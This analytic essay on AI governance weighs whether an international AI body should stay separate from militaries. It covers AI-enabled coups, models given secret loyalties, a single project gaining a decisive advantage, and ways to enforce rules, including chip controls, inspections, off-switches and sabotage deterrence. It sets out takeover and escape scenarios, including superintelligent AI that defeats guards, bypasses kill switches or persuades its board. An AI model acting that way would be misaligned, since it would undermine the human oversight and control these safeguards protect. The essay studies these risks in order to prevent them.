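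Separation could prevent the last step if the rule also covered contractors, because the body's models would then never design or run weapons. However, the director would normally enforce the rule, and in this scenario the director is the plotter.

Exclusive access lets a few people use much better AI than everybody else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar calculate that by 2030 a single project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI will by then use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which may well be wrong. But even a few million such workers could plan a campaign, find weaknesses in a constitution or break into computers for whoever commanded them.

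In one scenario, a government centralises AI development and reserves the best hacking abilities for the president and a few officials. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. In another, a company automates its own research and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that attack military and political leaders.

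Separation could make both of these coups easier, because the army is the target in each and would be less able to defend itself without the best AI. Forethought recommends giving powerful hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, especially in AI projects and the military, and monitoring how they use them. A ban on all military users would keep these abilities from the military's own security staff. The body's staff could instead find flaws in the army's systems and send it the fixes, but if the plotters worked at the body, the army would be relying on them for protection.

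### Dividing the force instead

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would let armies use AI but divide control of it so that nobody commands enough to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to give orders through them. Alternatively, large groups of machines could act together only when several people approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Governments would buy from several suppliers, which would use AI from different projects, and every autonomous weapon would have an off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, they suggest a rule that AI weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers alone to deal with an insurrection.

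Rulers have long divided their human forces. Many "counterbalance" the army with presidential guards, militarised police or other armed forces outside its command. To study the results, the political scientist Erica De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years and combined them with case studies, including cases where the ruler fell (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

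Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced their armies with other armed forces. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) concludes that this is mainly because counterbalancing gives some soldiers a reason to resist. For example, a presidential guard can expect a military government to disband it. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin compared sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed, and found this threat of resistance much more important than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across separate forces.

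Matthews (2025) found a related effect in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and an independent presidential guard made capture much less likely.

But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers may resent a rival that takes their money and status. De Bruin acknowledges that the causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a new force. The type of force seems to matter too. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and intelligence services preceded more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

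Counterbalancing also makes civil war more likely after a coup attempt. Most coup attempts do not lead to one, but De Bruin found that they did so more often where an armed counterweight existed. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 grew into a civil war. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin (2016) says that about a quarter of civil wars begin when a country's security forces split after a failed coup, and argues that the danger is greatest when several independent forces are stationed near the centre of government.

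De Bruin's data cover traditional military coups, mostly in countries where the norm against them is weaker than in the United States. The data provide little evidence about executive coups. All the forces in the data were also human, which matters when using it to decide what an army should do with AI.

Suppose an army buys a fifth of its drones from each of five suppliers, and one supplier's drones have a secret loyalty. The plotter then controls 20 per cent of the drones, twice the share that Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup. If the other suppliers have trained their drones to do nothing when orders conflict, the coup may succeed even though 80 per cent of the drones have no secret loyalty. Unlike a presidential guard, drones have no reasons of their own to fight, so their designers would have to specify when they should resist. The drones might then end up fighting one another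 in the capital.

An international AI body could help to divide control. It might supply the AI for one fifth of the drones, or be one of several parties whose approval a large group of them needed before acting. Both roles would involve military work, so a ban on military users would rule them out, but a rule that no defence ministry may give the body orders would not. Both would also have a drawback, since officers who resent a presidential guard would be unlikely to welcome a foreign official with a veto over their drones, particularly during a war.

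### Protecting a single project from a coup

Control is hardest to divide when there is only one project to develop the most advanced AI. Nobody outside it would understand its methods well enough to find a secret loyalty in its models, and any AI system it used to audit itself might share that loyalty. With no competitors, it would have less reason to let others use its best models. An army that bought AI from it would depend on a single supplier. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other dangers, such as a race between developers or the theft of model weights.

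Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest several precautions if governments centralise anyway. They prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees and courts would oversee the work, ideally along with allied countries. Formal rules would forbid anyone from using the AI for personal or party advantage, and the project's senior officials would need the power to check one another.

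They also want security measures that protect against the chief executive. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Immediately after training, the project would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model weights and store it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. In an international project, each member could keep a copy and check it regularly. This would reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty that somebody had inserted during training.

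An international body offers some protection against a coup because some of its overseers work for other governments, so the host state's president cannot dismiss them. Separation from the military would add to this protection by keeping command of the AI project and command of the troops in different hands. A coup would be easiest for someone who held both. Holding two posts can remove a check on power, as when Captain Rickover's positions in the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission let him approve his own requests. Barring serving officers and defence officials from running the body would at least force plotters to recruit someone else. This rule would help even if navies could use the models, so it is much less restrictive than a full ban on military users.

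### Equal access and unequal factories

Suppose that the United States and China share a civilian AI body, have equal access to its models, and keep their militaries from using them. The American lead in AI would no longer be a direct advantage. But each country could still turn its economic gains into military strength, and those gains might be very unequal. China builds roughly half of the world's merchant ships, and the United States builds less than 1 per cent. A model that made every shipyard twice as productive would add far more to China's naval potential than to America's, even if neither navy used it.

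A very simple model shows what sharing does to the balance. Let a country's military strength depend on how much AI it can use and how well it can convert AI into weapons:

strength = access × conversion

If the United States has ten times China's access to AI, and China is five times better at turning AI into military strength, the United States is twice as strong. With equal access, China is five times as strong. These numbers are only illustrative, because real strength also depends on nuclear weapons, allies and geography. But sharing the AI equalises only access, so it could either make the countries more equal or shift the advantage to the one with better factories.

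How much this matters depends on how long conversion takes. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, and in 1944 it was producing about one aircraft an hour, so a rival would have had up to three years to respond. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could shorten such periods drastically, because AI from one project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and general-purpose robots could build the resulting weapons. The need to test prototypes and supply factories with materials could still slow the process a great deal.

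Separation could give governments some time to respond to a rival that sought AI-designed weapons. If both armies kept away from the shared models, that rival would have to break the rules openly or use weaker models of its own. A year's warning would be enough to respond, but a few weeks might not be. The rule could also encourage governments to prepare for its collapse by building civilian factories that they could quickly convert to military use.

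For oversight within a country, Forethought recommends judging machinery by what it could produce instead of by its official purpose. Applying this approach between countries would require inspectors in drone and robot factories as well as in data centres. Inspectors would have many more sites to visit, and the factories' owners would have ordinary commercial secrets to protect.

Sharing AI between rivals would also limit the power someone could gain through a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a coup in the leading AI country could give the plotters control of much of the world, because their country might already be able to dominate the others. If rivals had the same models, someone who seized power in the United States or China would control that country but would not have an overwhelming lead over the others. This protection comes from sharing the models, so it would remain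 even if armies used them too.

### Could the body become a world government?

In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar of Forethought assume that engineers can make AGI follow the instructions of the project's board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone stopped it. It might automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It might also decide to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative but plausible.

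They think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A national project has no government over it, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply chip-making components, unless they received the model weights. An international consortium might avoid even these threats, because its members would have more combined armed force, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

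MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a consortium, because a company's AGI might obey its chief executive and because they expect the government to seize a successful company anyway, in haste and without involving other countries. If one member of a consortium became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. This trades weaker checks from outside for stronger checks from inside, which is worthwhile only if the inside checks work. But the voting arithmetic showed that in MacAskill's design, one member could outvote all the others on ordinary matters.

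Separation from the military could weaken the outside checks further. If the body had a monopoly on AGI and refused to serve any army, no army would have comparable AI, so none would be able to resist the body's model.

The argument holds only if the leap in capability is fast, sustained and concentrated. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its research becomes ten times as fast, and the rival's research speeds up equally when it reaches the same point. If the speed-up lasts a year for each, the project's lead grows to five years of ordinary progress within six months and stays there for another six. If the speed-up lasts only two months, the lead peaks at two years and is back to six months by the end of the eighth month, which would leave the project much less time to disarm anybody.

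Concentration matters because a project that depends on outsiders has to bargain with them. A superintelligent system might design an excellent robot, but if other countries make the motors and chips, they can refuse to sell them. The risk also falls if progress is gradual enough for governments to notice it and demand access. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be.

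If these premises fail, the body would be an important organisation with competitors, and the worry about world government would mostly disappear. Armies could buy comparable models elsewhere, so they would lose less from separation, but it would also achieve less. A president with a loyal robot army could still stage a coup without a lead over other countries, so slow progress would only postpone that danger.

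### With force or without it

A body without armed force would depend for protection on the army best placed to seize its data centres. If the body had enough force to defeat that army, it could also threaten other members and might become the monopoly its founders wanted to prevent. It would face this dilemma even if it only wanted to defend its own buildings. Whether it could enforce its rules on others without an army is a separate problem.

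One option is a small guard drawn from several member states. During the Cold War, the American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but attacking them would have meant fighting three governments. Canadian, Japanese and Dutch soldiers at a data centre in Texas could serve the same purpose. They would be too few to threaten the United States, but the American government could not seize the building without openly confronting their governments.

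De Bruin's findings partly support this idea, because soldiers with their own reasons to resist make a seizure less likely to succeed. The findings also point to its main danger, that a failed seizure could turn into a larger fight, in this case between allies. The guard would deter the host only if the other governments were willing to risk that fight. They might not be if the host already had a copy of the model and could use it against them.

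The body could instead rely on powers to stop AI systems from running, such as split keys and off-switches in chips. These can disable a captured data centre but cannot conquer a country, so they seem safer than soldiers. They become more coercive as people depend more on the AI. If a member's hospitals, banks and power grid all ran on the body's model, a threat to switch it off could work like a blockade. Members could reduce this danger by keeping older systems that work without the body, although they would have to pay for backups they might never use.

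Another approach is to write the limits into the AI, so that it refuses to help anyone seize power, including its owners. But someone has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases. Forethought examines several possibilities and finds problems with each:

- The AI could follow what the authors of the rules meant, but the authors might have had intentions that nobody else knew about.
- It could defer to a committee, as people defer to a court. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to govern, though, while AI trained to defer completely would obey it.
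- It could interpret the text for itself, and might then accept a loophole that no reasonable person would.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see more promise in AI that predicts what a committee would decide if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but they admit this is hard to define. They recommend testing the rules on a huge number of strange cases before deploying the AI. For an international body, the committee would probably be its board. If the AI always obeyed the board, the board would have more power than any court has today, no matter how many countries had seats on it.

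Governments could also avoid having a single project. Several projects with similar models could check one another's systems for secret loyalties and deter one another from attempting a takeover. This deals with the dilemma more directly than a guard or a switch, because no project would have a monopoly to abuse. However, it would continue the race that a single project was supposed to end. The projects might still agree to slow down together, but each would worry that another was cheating.

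MacAskill and Hadshar want the body to reassure countries outside it, partly because a frightened government might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the project's data centres. The body's promises to these countries are most believable while they can still punish it for breaking them. Once it had a decisive advantage, outsiders would depend entirely on its goodwill, so any real transfer of power, such as giving them some of the keys, would have to happen before the body's AI was strong enough to let it ignore their objections.

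These measures could work reasonably well for a body with a modest lead in AI. None looks reliable for a body whose AI is years ahead of everyone else's, because it might defeat the guards, bypass the switches and persuade the board. Preventing such a large lead would do more to avoid a monopoly on force than any rule about who may use the models.

| Level | Separation helps when | It does nothing when | It harms when |
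|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a state | Armies cannot get comparable AI elsewhere, so plotters still need soldiers; or the rule stops one person from commanding both the body and troops | The army buys AI from another supplier, or the leader relies on police, prosecutors and officials | The body's leaders, or officials with access to its AI, use it against an army that has nothing comparable |
| Between states | All the rivals obey it, and converting civilian industry takes long enough for others to respond | A country's advantage comes from its economy, or it can convert its factories within weeks | Only some rivals obey it |
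| The body itself | It keeps any one member's generals from controlling the body, and other projects have similar AI | The body builds no advanced AI | The body has a monopoly and a large lead, so no army can resist it |

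## How would a body without an army enforce its rules?

A few Canadian and Japanese soldiers might deter a host state from seizing an AI body's data centre, but they could not stop a government elsewhere from training a forbidden model, so someone else would have to. Baruch's 1946 plan for automatic punishments had the same gap. The proposals rely on four means of enforcement, listed roughly from mildest to harshest.

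| Means | Who carries it out | How fast it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from chips, models and trade | Chip companies and the governments that control their exports | Hours for access to models, a year or more for chips | States that make their own chips or already have enough |
| Inspection and chip tracking | The body's inspectors, with help from national intelligence agencies | About a day, once somebody knows where to look | Small hidden sites, and states that can veto a visit |
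| Referral to the UN Security Council | Fifteen governments decide, and all UN members are supposed to apply the sanctions | Days if the great powers agree, years if they do not | The five permanent members and states they protect |
| Force | The armies or hackers of willing members | Hours to weeks after a decision | Nuclear powers, and models that somebody has already copied |

### Cutting off chips and models

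The plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought would bar a country that lost its "good standing" from trading in AI or using the project's models. Only members could buy advanced chips, so a non-member could not buy them even if it obeyed every rule.

One test of good standing, read literally, is whether a country has ever tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission. A country that had done so could never regain good standing, so the penalty would give it no reason to change. Belfield's proposed chip agreement is better designed in this respect, because its members could resume sales to a state that came back into compliance.

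The project could cancel a country's access to its models within hours, but the chips the country already owned would keep working and become more useful. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would in two years achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^27 today. Unless the project had lowered the limit by then, the country could have a model as capable as one well over today's limit without breaking the rule.

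Exclusion is possible because few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield reports that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. He thinks a useful register of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

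These companies and their governments therefore have power of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could block sales of the machines regardless of what the project's board decided. MacAskill's penalties would also hardly work without the cooperation of Taiwan, which is not one of the founding members in his proposal.

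Under the draft treaty, both enforcement and decisions on whether a country is in good standing need two thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, could therefore block any penalty against itself or a friendly country. Chip-making countries could partly make up for this weakness through their control of equipment. Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold it from the United States or sell it to China. But the United States could retaliate, since ASML's best machines use light sources made in California.

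The government that runs the controls can also relax them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that American controls on chip sales to China had such broad support that they would continue for the foreseeable future. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weakened chip, the H20, for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. If an AI body had relied on these controls as its main penalty, the US government would have been selling exemptions from that penalty.

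China is the hardest country to exclude. It is developing its own chips, and it processes most of the world's rare earths, which many high-technology industries need. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, then suspended many of them in a truce with the United States. Exclusion would hurt a small country without such leverage far more. Belfield concedes that states such as the United Arab Emirates could see the system as unfair, much as critics see the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

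### Finding the chips

A breach has to be found before anyone can punish it. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, each state would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, including serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

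Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a register lists a million chips and the owners have secretly moved 10,000 of them. Inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips were missing, they would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance.

Random checks cannot find chips that nobody registered. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find a site with 1,000 chips, and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A thousand H100s would reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days at full speed, or perhaps a month under realistic conditions. A state could therefore exceed the limit at a site that inspectors might never find. One model trained this way would probably not be catastrophic, because the limit is deliberately low, but the state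 could train more.

When evidence points to a particular site, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours and search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. They would be much more likely to catch a guilty government removing chips than removing a model. The government could copy a large model onto a few disks and erase the originals before the inspectors entered, but 10,000 H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes.

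The Executive Council has to approve each surprise visit by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto visits to their own data centres. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Even that rule may not be enough, because no state is known to have requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Under the AI agreement, routine monitoring of declared sites and each power's own spying would partly make up for the veto.

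### Two cases that reached the Security Council

The IAEA has no army either, and it has twice reported a state that later faced years of UN sanctions. North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two suspected waste sites. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of those sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

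The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council that April. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in October 2006, tested a bomb. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the first referral, but North Korea has continued to build weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

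An exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant in Iran in 2002, and inspectors then found nuclear activities that Iran had not declared. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Iran accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal that lifted most of the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits.

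On 12 June 2025 the board again declared Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes damaged the plants but left the inspectors knowing less than before. American forces fought Iran again in 2026.

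The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contained one mechanism that an AI agreement could copy. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach by Iran, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the Council cannot force a great power to apply sanctions it rejects.

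In both countries, inspectors found evidence of a breach long before the country could have finished a weapon, which gave diplomats years to negotiate. A forbidden training run might take only months. Scher and colleagues would therefore give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. A faster procedure would help against a small country, but it would not get the United States or China to vote for sanctions against itself.

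### The army that the UN never received

The founders of the UN intended the Security Council to have troops on call. Article 43 of the UN Charter commits all members to provide forces, bases and rights of passage. Each member was to settle the terms in a special agreement with the Council, but no state has ever concluded one.

Military chiefs from the five permanent members tried to agree on general principles in 1946 and 1947. The United States suggested 20 divisions with a large air force, and the Soviet Union suggested 12 with a much smaller one. The Soviet Union also wanted each of the five to contribute forces of the same size and kind, which would have limited the United States to what the weakest member could send. The others preferred contributions of comparable overall value, so that the Americans could supply most of the ships and aircraft.

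The five permanent members of the Security Council also disagreed about where the troops should be stationed. The Soviet Union wanted them kept at home, because it feared that the Western powers would use a UN force as a reason to keep bases near its borders. By August 1948 the talks had reached a deadlock. Each of the five could have vetoed the force's use against itself, so they had failed to agree even on an army that could only be used against smaller countries.

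Since then, the Council has relied on countries to volunteer forces. It backed the American-led forces that fought in Korea in 1950 and against Iraq in 1991, but the United States largely ran both wars. It would be even harder for an AI body to get binding promises of help in advance, because its most useful weapon might be hacking. No government would show its partners the security flaws it planned to exploit, since one leak would let the target fix them.

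### Permission to attack

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members do not have to pledge forces, but any party may act alone if it has credible evidence that a country, whether or not it signed, is trying to build superintelligence. That party could hack the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. It must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

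This permission is very broad because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run about one twentieth the size of GPT-4's could therefore legally justify an airstrike, although the draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

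The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret. States that signed the AI agreement could promise not to object to such attacks on one another, but they could not make that promise for states that had not signed.

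### Sabotage without a central enforcer

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states can restrain one another without a central enforcer. If one state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals will fear that it might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They would therefore want to sabotage the project, and large data centres are hard to protect. A government that expects sabotage should decide not to start.

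Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A rival would start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Bombing would come later, followed by threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think this standoff already exists and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. To make it safer, they recommend that governments tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

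Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several critics. One objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A simple formula makes this precise. Let V be the value of success, q the chance that sabotage works, and C the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with giving up. Racing is worthwhile if

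(1 − q) × V > q × C

If C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If C is a quarter of V, the threat deters only when sabotage has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. V would be very high for a leader who expected to dominate the world, which raises that threshold for any given C. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it does not stop the race, because the racing state has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions. That is reasonable, but weaker than the claim that the threat will prevent superintelligence.

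Speed is another problem. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, argues that once AI systems do all the research, progress might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that governments could choose an earlier warning sign. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Abecassis works, says this kind of plan assumes outsiders can see a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time. Nobody has tested that assumption. A government could reduce the danger by setting its limit early, but it would then have to threaten attacks over projects that still looked fairly harmless.

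Critics also worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack a project that was not dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this risk, and that talks and inspections would reduce it. They are right that the risk would exist without their plan, but a government that has prepared its attacks and announced when it will use them may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

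In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that MAIM would work. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney argue that states could not rely on retaliation or be sure who had attacked them, as they can with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, so the saboteur does not have to be identified. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That case shows that a strong state can delay a weaker one's programme by force, but the missing uranium suggests that it is hard to be sure the programme has ended.

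Deterrence by sabotage would also create a problem for an international body that built AI itself. China would have as much reason to sabotage a coalition led by the United States as to sabotage a purely American project. This deterrence works only if data centres remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify them. But MacAskill's project needs security strong enough to keep every foreign intelligence service out.

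### What enforcement does to independence

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, using staff and eavesdropping equipment lent by governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq's leadership. By then, American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. Inspections resumed almost four years later under a new commission, whose staff were employed by the UN rather than lent by governments.

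The IAEA also accepts tips from intelligence agencies, but its own inspectors check them, and it must keep what it learns confidential. An AI inspectorate could do the same. Scher and colleagues instead propose a technical body that would rely on members' intelligence agencies to find secret projects and would have to give everything it learned to the United States and China. Their draft also allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. The two countries with the strongest armies could therefore learn a great deal about everyone else's computers while revealing less about their own.

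Exclusion from trade leaves the body most independent of the military, since customs officers and chip companies can carry out most of the enforcement. Inspection is compatible with independence if the body employs its own inspectors and sends no raw intelligence back to governments. Using force would make the body dependent on the military, even if no defence ministry funds it or appoints its director. If the body asks a member's air force to destroy a data centre, that member's government decides whether to enforce the rule, and it is unlikely to enforce it against itself.

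## Which designs concentrate control over advanced AI, and which spread it?

An AI body that relies on one member's air force or chip exports gives that member power beyond its votes, so comparing voting rules is not enough. The table below compares the designs by how many organisations may develop the most advanced AI, who can make decisions about that AI without anyone else's consent, who could take it over, whom each design leaves out, and what could still restrain the people in charge if they all agreed to abuse the AI.

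Most of the rows follow proposals described earlier. A national project would put all American AI development under the US government. In the second row, today's private companies would continue under tighter regulation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the network of public labs as an alternative to a single world laboratory.

| Arrangement | Developers | Who can decide alone | Who could seize it | Whom it excludes | Outside check |
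|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | One, plus rivals abroad | The country's leader, within the law | The leader, or the project's head | All other countries | Courts and legislature at home, rival states abroad |
| Regulated private companies | Several | Each chief executive, until a regulator objects | The host government | Countries without a leading company | Competitors, regulators and courts |
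| Open global investment | One or several | Whoever controls most of the votes, until the host government objects | The host government | People with no savings to invest | Regulators, and competitors if there are any |
| US-led coalition | One, plus any rivals that stay outside | The United States, on ordinary matters | The United States, or the contractor | Countries not in good standing | Rival states |
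| Sole world developer | One | Unclear, because the proposal has no voting rules | The host state, or the laboratory's leaders | Countries that do not sign, and all private developers | Almost none |
| Network of public labs | Two to nine | Nobody, if the labs are really independent | Each host state, but only its own lab | Private developers, and countries without a lab | The other labs |
| Inspectorate over many developers | As many as can afford the chips | Each developer, within the rules | Each host state, for companies on its soil | Countries that break the rules | Inspectors, competitors and chip exporters |
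| Halt | None above the limit | Nobody can change the limits for good, but the United States and China can each block a change | States could seize the registered chips, but no superintelligence would exist | Everyone who wants more advanced AI | Foreign intelligence services, and the threat of attack |

The national project and the sole world developer each put one organisation in charge. The world developer would be harder for one person to misuse, because it would answer to many governments instead of one. But if somebody did misuse it, no one outside would have comparable AI. A national project has rivals abroad, so if an American president misused it, China might still have AI good enough to resist.

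A network of labs may be a good compromise, depending on what the labs share. A government that seized one lab would still face the others. But if all the labs use the same model weights, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one, and if one council approves every training run, the network is effectively a single project at several sites. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a network of independent labs would make security and control harder.

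An inspectorate allows any number of developers, but few organisations could afford to develop frontier AI. Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million and thought it could reach $10–100 billion within a decade. Building the computing cluster is a separate cost, typically about ten times that of the run. He expected these costs to rule out almost everyone except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, the AI companies in partnership with them, and their Chinese equivalents. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also dominate the chip supply chain. If they acted together, they could decide who developed frontier AI, even under rules that let anyone try.

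Having several developers also makes it harder for any one of them to hold back. Bostrom notes that if one company refuses to build a harmful but profitable product, a competitor may build it. He sees an advantage in keeping companies and governments separate, because each then has the power to obstruct the other. That advantage would shrink if the government became a company's main customer and placed officials inside it.

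### Controls that can work both ways

Governments could add controls on chips to any of these arrangements. One such control is the lock described earlier, which lets a large training run start only if every party approves. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such a lock could spread power, because nobody could start a dangerous run alone, or concentrate it, because each party could stop everyone else. A government with a veto could also demand favours in return for its approval.

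Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices and then sell them or rent them out. The reserve could slow AI development everywhere by releasing fewer chips, and it could refuse customers it did not trust. They warn that this might give too much power to the member states, or even to the individual officials running the reserve. One office could therefore decide how fast all AI companies progress, even if there were a dozen of them.

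None of the five tests covers the possibility that people lose control of AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state that builds superintelligence to dominate its rivals might end up dominated by it, along with everyone else. It would then hardly matter who had held the votes. An arrangement that spreads control widely but makes this outcome more likely could be worse than a more concentrated one.

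### Bostrom's measure of inequality

The table does not say how unequal each arrangement is. Bostrom's Gini coefficients put a number on this, with higher figures meaning more inequality. To calculate one, line up the world's people from the smallest stake to the largest. Then draw a curve showing what fraction of the total the bottom 10 per cent own, the bottom 20 per cent, and so on. If B is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is

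G = 1 − 2B

For a project that all Americans own equally, the curve stays at zero for the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. It then rises in a straight line to 1 over the last 4.2 per cent. The area under it is a thin triangle:

B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

This gives a Gini coefficient of 0.958, which Bostrom rounds to 0.96.

His figure for world share ownership, 0.90 to 0.92, is less certain because standard databases do not measure it precisely. He starts from an estimate of 0.89 for all the world's wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 per cent own about 35 per cent of all wealth but 54 per cent of publicly traded shares.

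Bostrom thinks the gap between the two arrangements is wider than these numbers indicate. Governments in many countries would tax the profits of a widely owned company and spend the money on people who own no shares. If several companies competed, customers would also gain from lower prices. He also doubts that all Americans would have an equal say in a national project.

The same method works for the coalition that MacAskill proposes. The United States would have 52 of the founders' 67 points of equity, or 77.6 per cent. The other eight founders have about 420 million people, or 5.1 per cent of the world's population, and would have 22.4 per cent of the founders' equity. If everyone in those eight countries had an equal stake, the area under the curve would be

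B = ½ × 0.051 × 0.224 + ½ × 0.042 × (0.224 + 1) = 0.031

The Gini coefficient is then about 0.94. Adding eight countries more than doubles the number of owners but lowers the coefficient by only 0.02, because most of the equity stays in the United States and more than 90 per cent of the world's people still have none.

### Why ownership is a poor guide to control

Small changes in ownership can greatly affect control without moving the index much, and the reverse is also possible. The table shows some variations on the coalition, assuming that every share carries a vote.

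| Who owns the project | Gini coefficient | US share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
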